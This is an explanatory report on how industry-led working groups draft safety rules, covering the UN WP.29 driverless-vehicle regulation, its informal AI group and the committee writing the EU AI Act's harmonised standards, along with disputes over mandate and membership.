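# Industry-led technical working groups as authors of binding safety requirements for AI

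## What are technical working groups, and how does their text become binding?

A technical working group is a small body of experts that drafts detailed rules, which a higher body then votes on or endorses. Governments and standards organisations turn to such groups when a safety rule needs more engineering knowledge than a legislature has, for instance on how firmly a car seat must hold in a crash or how a company should test a self-driving vehicle. Many of the experts work for companies that will have to obey the rules, hence the label "industry-led". The label covers different arrangements. At the UN forum for vehicle rules, governments chair the groups and hold all the votes, and carmakers help write the text. On many standards committees, company employees fill most of the seats. Since 2023 the European Union has relied on standards committees to supply the detail of its AI Act, and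 the same method could be used for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of developers build.

### A driverless-vehicle rule, from draft to vote

On 24 June 2026 governments meeting in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They met as the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the UN body that sets common vehicle rules. The rules exist in two versions, UN Regulation No. 185 and a "global technical regulation", because WP.29 administers two treaties with different memberships. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, mainly through a safety management system (a company's processes for finding, controlling and monitoring safety risks) and a safety case (a structured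 argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). They must also keep monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are on the road.

The text was written by an informal working group, a kind of group that develops proposals for WP.29 without having to follow the formal UN rules of procedure. Canada's representative spoke for the group's six co-chairs in November 2025, according to *Third progress report on the development of a GTR and UN Regulation* (2025) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects WP.29's papers. The session reports under GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describe the next steps. By March 2026 the draft had been adopted by GRVA, the permanent working party for automated and connected vehicles, with some provisions still in square brackets. In May GRVA's experts noticed that the drafting group had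 left out the agreed content of one working paper, and they revised the documents themselves. GRVA then had the text sent to two committees for a vote, one for each treaty. In June one committee adopted Regulation No. 185 and the other established the global technical regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

Only governments and the EU belong to those committees, so carmakers can help write the text but can't vote on it. The international carmakers' association, OICA, had an expert at GRVA in May, and its representative had told WP.29 in March that the industry was satisfied, but it had no vote in June. Governments can do both. Japan and China, for example, both vote on global technical regulations and both helped develop this one. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair who presented the regulation for the vote was Japan's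 representative. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported a statement by China's industry ministry that China had led the drafting of the core contents and submitted dozens of technical proposals.

### The 1958 Agreement

The older of the two treaties dates from 1958, and its current text is Revision 3 (United Nations, 2016). The United Nations treaty register lists 60 countries and regional organisations that have joined as contracting parties, including Japan and the EU. The United States, China, Canada and India have not joined.

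Each country has one vote, and the EU's representative may deliver the votes of its member states. A vote needs a quorum of half the parties, and a new regulation needs four-fifths of those present and voting. The threshold was two-thirds until Revision 3 raised it. According to the European Parliament, several parties had proposed the higher figure in 2014. In a March 2026 vote on a procedural amendment, 35 of 62 parties were present and voting, and all 35 were in favour, according to GlobalAutoRegs. (The figure of 62 fits the register's 60 if the EU is removed and Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, the three member states that are not parties in their own right, are added.) With 35 parties voting, a new regulation would need 28 votes, so the EU's 27 could easily block it but would fall one short of passing it alone.

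Lack of a quorum can also delay a vote. In 2026 the committee had to postpone votes on changes to Regulations No. 35 and No. 68 because too few parties took part, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) for the June session does not list either regulation among the acts that needed an EU position, which probably explains the shortfall.

After a successful vote, the UN Secretary-General notifies the parties, and the regulation is considered adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. With 62 parties, blocking a regulation takes 13 objections. A regulation approved in June therefore cannot become binding until about the end of the year. The Straits Times reported that the driverless rules would take effect in January 2027.

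Even then, a party may stay outside a particular regulation by notifying its disagreement or its intention not to apply it. Australia, South Korea and Viet Nam joined the treaty while declaring that none of the existing regulations bound them. A party that already applies a regulation can leave it on one year's notice. Once adopted, an amendment binds every party applying the regulation, including any that voted against it. A party can avoid the amendment only by giving notice that it will stop applying the whole regulation.

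Mutual recognition makes the treaty commercially important, because one approval under a regulation opens the markets of all the parties that apply it. A party that applies a regulation must accept the approvals that other parties have granted under it, without asking for further tests, documents or markings. It may keep its own national rules, but only as an alternative to the regulation. If it finds that approved products do not conform, it can ban their sale until the manufacturer and the approving country have fixed the problem.

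Companies become bound by UN regulations through domestic law. The regulations "will be binding on the Union", according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/433* (2025), and EU law incorporates them into its own approval system, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation. The European Commission says this arrangement let the EU repeal more than 50 of its own directives and replace them with UN regulations.

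The EU decides its votes in advance and in bundles. The Council's decision for March 2025 covered changes to 22 existing regulations and one new regulation, and the instruction was to vote for all of them. Its annex traces most of the texts to a paragraph in a working party's report. The June 2026 bundle covered changes to 95 existing regulations, many of them to accommodate driverless vehicles. The Commission sent its proposal to the Council on 1 June, about three weeks before the session, and described external expertise as "not relevant", although a technical committee on motor vehicles had reviewed the proposal. The vote is still more than a formality, since officials from the Commission and the member states sit in the lower-level bodies and can stop a text there. But anyone who wants to change the substance of a UN regulation has to do so in those bodies, because by the time of the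 vote there is little left to do except accept or refuse the text.

### Type approval and self-certification

The 1958 Agreement uses type approval, in which a public authority checks a manufacturer's vehicle or part design against the regulation and certifies it before sale. The manufacturer then certifies that each unit it sells is identical to the approved type. Under self-certification, no authority checks the design before sale. The manufacturer declares that it complies, and authorities may sample products already on the market.

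The United States uses self-certification, in which carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The road-safety agency, NHTSA, buys and tests cars and can order recalls. No American authority issues approvals, so the country has none to offer for mutual recognition. This is the usual explanation for its absence from the 1958 Agreement.

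Rules written for type approval can leave much to judgement, because an approval official can read a manufacturer's file and ask for more. Under self-certification, the manufacturer has to work out from the text alone what counts as compliance, so the 1966 Act requires federal standards to be "stated in objective terms". Japan's co-chair told WP.29 that the driverless rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Rules of that kind suit type approval better, but OICA's representative still praised the outcome for bridging the two certification regimes.

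### The 1998 Agreement

The newer treaty, the United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998), accommodates both systems. The United Nations register lists 40 parties, including the United States, China, Canada, India, Japan and the EU.

Its committee adopts global technical regulations by consensus, meaning that no party present and voting objects. Abstaining counts as not voting. A party that objects must explain why in writing within 60 days, or the committee treats it as having voted in favour. A single government can therefore block a text, which it cannot do under the 1958 Agreement.

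The duty that follows a successful vote is correspondingly weak. A party that voted in favour must submit the regulation to its national rule-making process and try to reach a decision "expeditiously". If it decides against adoption, it has 60 days to notify the Secretary-General and give its reasons. A party that has not decided after a year must report on progress annually. Parties may also let in products that meet the global regulation without writing it into their own law, and they remain free to set stricter rules. A global technical regulation has force only in countries that choose to adopt it, whereas a UN regulation under the 1958 Agreement binds a country unless it opts out.

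In China, for example, the industry ministry is preparing mandatory national standards that build on the global regulation for driverless vehicles and add more detailed requirements for two levels of automation, together with rules on user training, according to Xinhua.

The 1998 Agreement requires the working party to submit, along with its recommended text, a written report setting out the data it considered, its reasons, and why it rejected the alternatives. All documents that the working party considers or generates must be publicly available. Organisations with UN consultative status, including industry associations and campaigning groups, may take part in its deliberations.

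### European harmonised standards

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to spell out the requirements of an EU law in detail. In 1985, the EU began limiting its product laws to "essential requirements" and leaving the technical detail to standards bodies. Three private organisations write these standards: CEN, CENELEC (for electrical matters) and ETSI (for telecommunications). Governments vote at WP.29 but not in CEN or CENELEC.

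The European Commission described its role in the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who was investigating the standards for the AI Act. The Commission first sends a formal request to one or more of the three European standards organisations. A technical committee then drafts the standard in working groups. For the AI Act, that committee is JTC 21, which is run jointly by CEN and CENELEC. Commission officials attend as observers without a vote and advise on the law, but they do not write the text.

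The finished draft goes out to public enquiry, in which the national standards bodies collect comments from anyone and the committee has to address them. The national bodies then hold a formal vote, in which larger countries' votes carry more weight. In each country, a national committee called a mirror committee decides the national body's position on European and international standards. If the vote succeeds, the Commission assesses the standard against the law and its own request. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can still object afterwards, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

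Once a standard is cited in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that anyone who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that proves compliance another way must work out for itself what a phrase like "appropriate" data governance means, assemble its own evidence, and wait to see whether an authority agrees.

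Sometimes the law also makes it more expensive to depart from a voluntary standard. Under the EU's Toy Safety Directive of 2009, a manufacturer that applies cited standards covering all the relevant requirements can assess its own toy, while one that departs from them must pay an independent body to examine it. Large companies can afford this and occasionally do it, but for most small ones the voluntary standard is effectively mandatory.

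The Court of Justice of the EU has twice had to decide the legal status of harmonised standards. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) concerned a Dublin youth centre whose floors cracked because the crushed rock beneath them contained pyrite. The builder sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU court about the European standard for such rock. The EU court held that it had the power to interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard whose reference is published in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. It gave weight to the legal effects of that publication and to the Commission's control over the standard-setting process. It also held that the standard did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the supplier had broken a private contract.

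In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), an American non-profit of that name, which publishes legal texts online, and an Irish partner challenged the Commission's refusal to give them four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission had argued that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell their texts. The court annulled the refusal, holding that because harmonised standards form part of EU law, there was an overriding public interest in letting people read them. It left open whether copyright can protect such texts.

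Neither judgment settled how open the drafting must be, which is still disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued to the Ombudsman that if standards are EU law, the rule of law also applies to the committees, including publication of who sits on them. The European Commission accepts that it must monitor the process in detail and check the final drafts. But it describes standardisation as "a private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based", and maintains that it cannot interfere with the technical substance if the procedure is sound and the content meets the law's essential requirements. Since 2016 it has also moved the references to standards from the Official Journal's communications series to its legislation series, which is hard to reconcile with treating the contents as a private matter.

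### Incorporation by reference in the United States

American agencies reach a similar result with fewer steps. An agency can give a private standard the force of law by naming it in a regulation, a practice called incorporation by reference. The federal vehicle safety standards incorporate test methods from SAE International, an engineers' association, and from the standards body ASTM. In 1995 Congress directed agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical.

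The effect is stronger than in Europe because compliance with the incorporated text is mandatory, rather than one way to gain a presumption of conformity. But the agency incorporates only one named edition and normally needs a new rule-making, with public comment, to adopt the next. As a result, the private committee cannot change the law by revising its own document, but some regulations cite editions that are decades old. Public.Resource.Org has also fought over access in the United States, where a federal appeals court in Washington held in 2023 that its free posting of incorporated standards was fair use under copyright law.

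### Why governments delegate

Knowledge is the strongest of the usual reasons for letting industry lead these groups. The people who understand how a braking system or a driving computer fails mostly work for the firms that build them, and those firms own much of the test data.

Technical working groups can revise rules quickly but can take years to write the first draft, which weakens speed as a reason for delegating to them. *Standardised bias?* (2025), a paper on the AI Act by the legal scholars Davis and Schmidt, makes the usual case that lawmakers can keep the statute general and leave the detail to more agile bodies. WP.29, for example, meets three times a year and can amend its regulations at every session. But in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), François Guichard, the secretary of GRVA, described the driverless regulation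 as the end of about a decade's effort. The AI Act's harmonised standards were still unfinished more than two years after the Commission's first request.

Trade incentives are strongest in the vehicle sector. Guichard said the regulation matters most because it replaces fragmented national approaches with a common framework, which gives manufacturers certainty and lets them sell across markets. The European Commission likewise recommended the June 2026 texts to the member states partly because of their "very positive impact" on the competitiveness of European carmakers. The 1998 Agreement aims both to remove trade barriers and to achieve high levels of safety, and its parties agreed that harmonisation should not lower protection in any of their jurisdictions.

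The worry is capture, in which the regulated industry steers rule-making away from the public interest and towards its own. A public authority has the final word in each of these procedures, but it mostly accepts or refuses a text whose details others have worked out, and the drafters hold most of the knowledge it would need to refuse with confidence. A company can therefore shape a rule without defeating it, by proposing the test method, the threshold or the exemption, and each proposal may be sound engineering. Davis and Schmidt raise another problem, which would remain even if every expert were disinterested. Some questions delegated as technical, such as how much bias in an AI system is acceptable, are questions of value on which engineers have no special authority. A standards committee must either answer them without a mandate or find a consensus among stakeholders that may not exist.

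## How does an informal working group at the UN vehicle forum draft a text?

Most drafting for WP.29 takes place two levels below the governments' vote. Six permanent working parties divide the technical work by subject, such as noise, lighting or automated vehicles. They often ask an informal working group to write the text, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Vehicle Regulations*. The informal group sends its proposal to its parent body because it cannot adopt anything itself. The parent body can change the proposal, return it or forward it to the next level.

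### What is informal about the groups

WP.29 is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and formal rules govern its sessions and those of the permanent working parties. UNECE's *Terms of Reference and Rules of Procedure* (1999), which WP.29 has since amended, requires sessions to be public and the secretariat, made up of UN staff, to publish the main documents six weeks in advance. WP.29 elects a government representative as its chair every year. Any representative can have their position recorded in the session report. When governments disagree, a majority of those present and voting decides, although the treaties set their own thresholds for regulations.

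WP.29 can create an informal group by a decision at an ordinary session, but it has to ask its parent body, the Inland Transport Committee, to add a permanent working party. An informal group starts without rules of procedure and agrees its own, along with its terms of reference, the document that sets its tasks. When a group on side impacts with poles first met, for example, Australia had already circulated a draft of both. One member proposed that all papers go to the group's secretary before a meeting and that anything needing a decision circulate two weeks ahead. Nobody objected, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the group sent the agreed text to its parent working party and WP.29 for endorsement. For the informal group on automated driving, the WP.29 secretariat proposed the rules of procedure, according to UNECE.

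Informality makes the work quick and cheap. The informal working group on artificial intelligence, for instance, scheduled its July 2026 session as a two-hour online meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs. But outsiders have no automatic right to attend or to read a full report, though the groups publish many of their papers and GlobalAutoRegs often adds a short summary.

### From a mandate to a vote

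A government usually proposes a new group, but the chair of a working party can too. In 2019 the chair of the working party GRVA submitted draft terms of reference for a new informal group. The secretariat then merged the governments' suggestions at the end of the session, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The terms of reference matter because members can later exclude a topic by arguing that it falls outside them. Governments sometimes fail to agree on the terms. Before WP.29's November 2024 session, UNECE (2024) warned that delegates might have to vote on the mandate of a group on periodic vehicle inspections, including who would chair it.

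Governments, industry associations and standards bodies all submit papers to the group in the same numbered series. AI-09-06, for example, is the sixth paper for the ninth session of the AI group, and "Rev.1" at the end marks a revision. The group's secretaries merge the papers into a consolidated draft, which the members then amend.

Square brackets in a draft mark words that the members have not yet agreed on. A government may also bracket a passage because its own ministries have not cleared it. Brackets let a group keep drafting despite a disagreement, and some stay in the text for a long time, as they did in the driverless-vehicle regulation. In October 2026 a group working on brake emissions was still discussing how to remove brackets from a global technical regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

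Informal groups seek consensus, as does WP.29 before it adopts a text, so one government's objection will generally delay a measure even where the treaty would allow a majority to adopt it. Members of an informal group know this, so they have reason to soften or drop contested wording before the text leaves the group.

A text meant to become a regulation then goes to the parent working party. One of the six working parties adopts each change before the WP.29 session that votes on it (European Commission, 2019). If a working party cannot settle part of a draft global technical regulation, WP.29 and the committee for the 1998 Agreement give guidance by consensus (UNECE, *World Forum for the Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations*, 2019).

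### The informal working group on artificial intelligence

Unlike the group that wrote the driverless-vehicle rules, the AI group reports directly to WP.29 and is writing a reference document, not a regulation. The document will describe how carmakers use AI in regulated safety systems, what can go wrong and how the industry manages the risks. It will not be binding, but approval authorities may consult it when they judge a manufacturer's AI, and a later regulation could use its definitions.

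Industry submitted the first text on the subject in July 2023, when GRVA received OICA's *Proposal for a draft resolution with guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In June 2024 WP.29 adopted UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), which probably grew out of OICA's draft, since the titles and subject match closely. Industry supplied the document's overview of AI use cases. One of its recommendations is that software updates to AI functions should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification.

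The United Kingdom then argued that approval authorities needed more help. According to UNECE, the UK representative pointed out that UN regulations on braking, steering and driver assistance require a functional safety assessment, but that no UN framework existed for assessing AI inside a safety-critical system. Germany supported creating a dedicated group.

In March 2025 the UK presented a formal proposal on behalf of itself and Germany. Manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, according to UNECE's *AI* (2025), and approval authorities and their testing organisations had no frame of reference for auditing how the companies had developed that AI. The two governments wanted the group to review the literature, write guidance on best practice, report back to WP.29 and consider whether further work was needed.

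Canada, China, the EU, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States supported the proposal. The EU's representative added that the result "should not prejudge" contracting parties' need to take further steps, such as drafting regulatory requirements under WP.29. The EU presumably wanted to prevent anyone from later citing voluntary guidance as a reason not to regulate.

WP.29 created the group at the same session and adopted its terms of reference in June 2025. It also accepted an American request that the leadership reflect WP.29's worldwide membership. The UK, Japan and the United States co-chair the group, according to UNECE's *AI informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). The co-secretaries, who handle the paperwork, represent three private organisations: IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards; CITA, the international association of vehicle inspection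 bodies; and SAE International. IEEE and SAE had volunteered in March 2025. Industry associations write part of the group's text.

### The dispute over the mandate

By early 2026 the group was behind schedule and wanted to change its task. The British co-chair took revised terms of reference to WP.29 in March. The original proposal was for a "best practice guidance document". The revised terms, set out in UNECE's *AI informal group* (2026), specified a "reference document including guiding questions and answers" and a review of "current and emerging practices". An approval official can measure a manufacturer against a statement of best practice but learns much less from a description of what companies currently do.

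The European Commission's representative doubted that the new terms would still meet the needs of some contracting parties, and asked whether the group just needed more time. Canada, France, Sweden, the UK and the United States defended the revision as a justified response to an ambitious one-year plan and supported what the session report calls a compromise. Sweden's representative added that in the longer run WP.29 would have to clarify how approval authorities should assess AI, the problem that had led the UK to propose the group. WP.29 adopted the new terms and agreed to consider an extension in June.

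At a GRVA session shortly before the group reviewed its mandate in Seoul, a co-secretary from SAE praised OICA's delegation for its strong engagement, and GRVA noted that OICA had prepared five presentations for Seoul, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Canada's representative encouraged the experts to engage with industry and not to treat the subject as ready for regulation. None of this shows that carmakers caused the change of mandate, which five governments defended at WP.29, citing workload.

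### What industry, Germany and Japan wanted

By mid-December 2025, OICA and CLEPA, the association of European car-parts suppliers, had jointly submitted a list of AI use cases. Germany, Japan and the European Commission's research centre had each submitted one too, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The secretaries merged the contributions. In the May 2026 list, perception, planning and motion control are high-priority driving functions. Systems that assess the driver and passengers, or monitor vehicle components, are listed as non-driving functions. Vehicle inspection and cybersecurity have lower priority.

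GlobalAutoRegs does not report how the German and Japanese lists differed from the industry's, or who contributed which entries to the merged list. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a later paper by OICA and CLEPA, from April 2026, gives high priority to perception, planning, motion control and driver assessment, and lower priority to inspection and cybersecurity. This nearly matches the ranking in the merged list, so industry at least had no obvious reason to contest it.

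The visible differences are in the risks and requirements. In April the group's running catalogue contained 23 risks, while OICA and CLEPA proposed 14 under the same five stages of an AI system's life, from specification to monitoring in use. A shorter list can be better if it merges overlapping entries, so the count alone is weak evidence of which list is better. Canada sent comments on the industry paper the next day.

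The UK instead proposed six additional risks concerning the company rather than the software. They included poor governance of AI safety, too little independence between the people who develop a system and those who verify it, and badly managed suppliers. The consolidated draft of 12 May added a category of "whole system" risks, including insufficient governance. The UK's paper is the most likely source of that category.

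Germany and Japan wanted the document to recommend requirements. In their joint paper of 27 May, they proposed that developers classify the level of risk, derive requirements from it, set test criteria and thresholds, control dataset quality and keep evaluating the system throughout the vehicle's life. AAPC, which represents large American carmakers, wanted a document that would state facts in neutral language and support future regulatory discussions without pre-empting them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. AAPC's position sounds like the EU's warning of March 2025, but the EU wanted to keep regulation possible, whereas a strict rule of neutrality would keep the German and Japanese recommendations out of the text.

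### Draft AI-09-06 in June 2026

Draft AI-09-06 was the first consolidated version the group prepared for WP.29. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it drew on the original British and German proposal and on five papers from the March session, all of which China had submitted for the literature review. China contributed these papers without holding a chair or secretary post in the group.

Seven sets of comments reached the group between 27 May and 4 June, around its session in London on 3 and 4 June.

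| Submitter | Requests |
|---|---|
| Germany and Japan | Insert recommended requirements for using AI in regulated safety systems |
| CITA | Make AI systems inspectable throughout a vehicle's life, with standardised access to diagnostic data; cover inspectors' own use of AI |
| France | Keep the risks of unreliable uncertainty estimates and manipulated inputs; prefer the secretariat's wording on three mitigations; delete an industry proposal in an annex |
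| AAPC | Use neutral, factual language; put tables and bibliographies in annexes |
| Canada | Expand the risk descriptions, including bias, and add examples from vehicles |
| OICA and CLEPA | Add safety benefits; merge organisational risks with other risks; cut a paragraph on bias; reduce the table of risk-management practices to references and titles |
| United States | Put sections in brackets until internal consultations finish; mark parts as outside the group's mandate |

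Canada and the industry associations disagreed about bias. Canada wanted the draft to describe it as a systematic disparity in performance, as when a camera system detects some kinds of pedestrian less reliably than others. OICA and CLEPA wanted to delete the paragraph on such disparities and keep the one before it. GlobalAutoRegs does not report which side prevailed.

The group revised the draft twice and sent the third revision to WP.29. It limited the use cases in section 3 to driving functions, removed section 6 and a section on "other use cases", and incorporated the risks that span a system's whole life into sections 4 and 5. GlobalAutoRegs reports these changes but doesn't name who asked for them, and one can only guess from the comments.

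OICA and CLEPA had ranked driver assessment among the high-priority use cases in April, which is evidence that they did not want to limit the section to driving functions. The United States had marked some passages as outside the mandate, and those may have included the non-driving uses. At the April session someone had already objected to including adaptive headlights, and the summary in GlobalAutoRegs does not name the objector either. The removal of "other use cases" probably also removed CITA's inspection proposals, even though CITA supplies one of the group's secretaries.

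The removal of section 6 is harder to explain because GlobalAutoRegs does not describe its contents. The German and Japanese paper was titled "Challenges of AI Implementation", which could be a section heading, but nothing links it to section 6. The two countries' recommendations seem to have failed for now. The summary of the text that WP.29 received, UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, covers uses, benefits, risks and "illustrative" practices, but mentions no recommended requirements. However, the seven whole-system risks in that version include inadequate organisational governance, so at least part of what the UK had asked for survived.

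Discussions at WP.29 itself are easier to trace because its reports identify the country behind each statement. For example, anyone can look up the Commission's objection to the revised mandate. In the informal group, the comment papers show what each member wanted and the next draft shows what changed, but a reader often has to guess how the comments led to the changes.

### The extension to June 2027

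In June 2026 the group told WP.29 that its working draft was unfinished and asked for more time, according to UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026). WP.29 extended the group's mandate by a year. The group must now deliver a formal document for the June 2027 session and submit it 12 weeks ahead, so it has to finish by about March.

At the group's July session, the co-chairs supported a "refresh" of the draft that would move the long table of risk-management practices to an annex and replace the risk-by-risk presentation with a thematic discussion of ideas that recur in international standards. AAPC had asked in June for tables to go into annexes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the refreshed version, dated 28 August, also partly reversed the June cuts by restoring driver assessment and vehicle monitoring in an annex of illustrative use cases.

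The group met again on 2 September and planned further sessions for 26–27 October in Tokyo, 24–25 November online and 26–28 January 2027 in Washington. It adopts each session's report at a later session, so the public record lags behind the work.

According to drafting guidance that GlobalAutoRegs listed in October, AAPC leads drafting of the introduction, which is to clarify the document's purpose and scope. OICA and CLEPA lead the section on uses and benefits, which is also to define terms. China and a participant listed only as "EME" lead the section on risk management. Nobody leads the section on risks, which members can change only by submitting individual requests.

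Industry associations lead two of the four sections, including those that set the scope and the vocabulary. They cannot settle the text alone, because any substantive change must go through the full group. The guidance also calls for conceptual, non-prescriptive language that favours neither of the two vehicle treaties. That suits a group that includes both type-approval and self-certification countries. It also gives approval authorities less to apply, although the UK first proposed the work for their benefit.

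### What the chair and the secretary decide

The chair and secretary influence the draft by deciding what the group works on next and which wording it starts from. They cannot adopt a text, extend the deadline or change the mandate without the parent body.

The chair of the AI group used that influence in April 2026 by ordering new text on how risks connect to use cases, and then an updated draft with tables of risks and practices. The secretariat was also told to restore the definitions of transformer and convolutional neural networks. None of the session summaries from March to July mentions a vote. When a group does not vote, the chair has to judge when support is broad enough to move on.

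A WP.29 chair has to act neutrally. Under the 1999 rules, the chair does not represent his or her country, and an alternate speaks and votes for it. The governments of the AI group's co-chairs had more freedom when WP.29 discussed the group's mandate in March 2026. The British co-chair presented the revised terms, and the UK and the United States, which also has a co-chair, were then among the five governments that defended them.

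The secretaries turn competing papers into one draft, and their wording becomes the default that members must argue to change. In June, for example, France compared the secretariat's text with alternative wording and preferred the secretariat's on three points. The secretaries' employers also have their own interests. In April, IEEE proposed adding its own standards on algorithmic bias, robustness testing and AI governance to the literature review, and the updated list in May included them. This is weak evidence of bias, because the standards are relevant and other members also proposed sources, but IEEE was both submitting material and helping to compile it.

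For the current round, the secretariat has drafted a form for change requests. Each proposed change needs its own form, with the submitter's affiliation, the old and new wording and the reasons for the change. The secretaries record whether the group accepted, amended, deferred or rejected the change, or whether the submitter withdrew it. If the group publishes the completed forms, readers can trace a change in the final document to the member that asked for it, which they cannot do for the cuts of June 2026.

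## Who takes part, and who can afford to?

Readers of the UN groups' papers can usually tell which government or association asked for what. Outsiders do not know for certain who belongs to JTC 21, the committee writing the EU AI Act's standards. Companies and consultancies supply most of its members by one count, but by another, most come from civil society, public authorities and universities, or work independently.

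### Two counts of one committee

The first count comes from *Bias baked in*, published by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025. The group searched LinkedIn for variants of "JTC21", added people whom others' posts clearly described as members, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages. This produced 143 names.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
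| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory does not break down the last group, which presumably includes staff of public authorities and standards bodies.

Corporations and consultancies together account for 78 of the 143 committee members, or 55 per cent. Without the consultancies, the share is 38 per cent, so industry has a majority only if consultants are counted as industry. Counting them that way is defensible, because Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several people on the committee, and insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the corporations have no office. But consultants can also work for ministries or small firms, and the researchers did not know who the clients were.

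The second count comes from a questionnaire on the nationality, gender and interests of the experts in the working groups, which a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness launched on 14 March 2025. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not say how many people had answered or how large each of the four groups was. The results are on a password-protected platform, so outsiders cannot check them. Thirteen months earlier, in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission had acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", though it had no official figures then either.

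Both counts can be right, partly because a self-employed consultant may well choose the label "independent" in a questionnaire, while Corporate Europe Observatory would class the same person under consultancies. In its sample of 143 people, academia, civil society and the unclassified 29 make up 65, or 45 per cent. If all 29 work outside industry, only seven of the 24 consultants would have to call themselves independent for the non-industry group to reach 72, a bare majority.

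The counts also cover different people. In January 2025 the Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the LinkedIn search missed at least a quarter of them. If the total was exactly 200, the search missed 57. If 36 of those worked outside industry, the non-industry side would have 101 members, a majority, even with every consultant counted as industry. The LinkedIn sample probably leans towards business, because consultants find clients there and civil servants do not, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume a bias in who advertises membership online.

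The questionnaire may be biased in the opposite direction, because the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) chairs the task group that sent it out, and people who care about inclusiveness are more likely to answer questions about it. A change in membership explains little of the difference, since the questionnaire went out only two months after the first count appeared. Company employees are probably the largest group on the committee, but the evidence does not show whether they and the consultants who work for companies form a majority.

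### Who speaks, who drafts and who pays

The first count gives only limited support to the claim that the largest technology companies dominate the committee. Nearly a quarter of the 54 corporate representatives, about 13 people, worked for American companies, as many as came from civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, Amazon two and Google at least one. Huawei, the only Chinese company in the sample, had four. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, most of which had one person there. The claim of dominance therefore depends on accounts of the meetings from interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting, several of them anonymous.

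One of them described experts from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and all turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who had followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also recalled experts from different countries defending each other's comments while working for the same company. Working groups proceed by consensus, and speakers in meetings are identified only by name and country, so a convenor who hears seven delegates agree may take it for broad support. These are recollections, and nobody has measured how often this happens.

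Drafting involves far fewer people than the member lists suggest. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write standards. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, said that a group often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it and set the framework for the text. Carmakers had a similar advantage at WP.29 in 2023, when their association submitted the first text on AI.

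The circle of drafters narrowed in October 2025, when the CEN-CENELEC Technical Board asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups to speed up six of its most delayed standards, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The Board wanted "already active experts" in these groups, with the ordinary working groups receiving the drafts for information and final comments. It also allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without the final formal vote if the public enquiry vote was positive. Some experts objected, and the chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of their concerns. Choosing experts who are already active is a sensible way to finish late standards, but it favours those who could afford to take part earlier.

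Neither count shows who pays. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent. On the committee's online platform, even the Commission's officials can see only which national standards body appointed an expert, not who employs them.

Groups representing small firms and consumers hold some influential positions. Small Business Standards (SBS), an EU-funded association for small firms, convenes the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important for the AI Act. The convenor decides when that group has reached consensus. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, has experts in all the working groups.

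### How one company gains several voices

Experts in a JTC 21 working group speak for themselves, but the national delegations make the strategic decisions and vote on the drafts. Each delegation must follow the position its mirror committee agreed at home. A company can join the national standards body in every country where it has a branch, Dornier said. After paying the membership fee, it can ask to join the delegation. A firm with offices in ten member states can therefore argue its case in ten mirror committees before JTC 21 meets. Shrishak would advise such a company to send its best people to Germany and France and repeat the message everywhere else.

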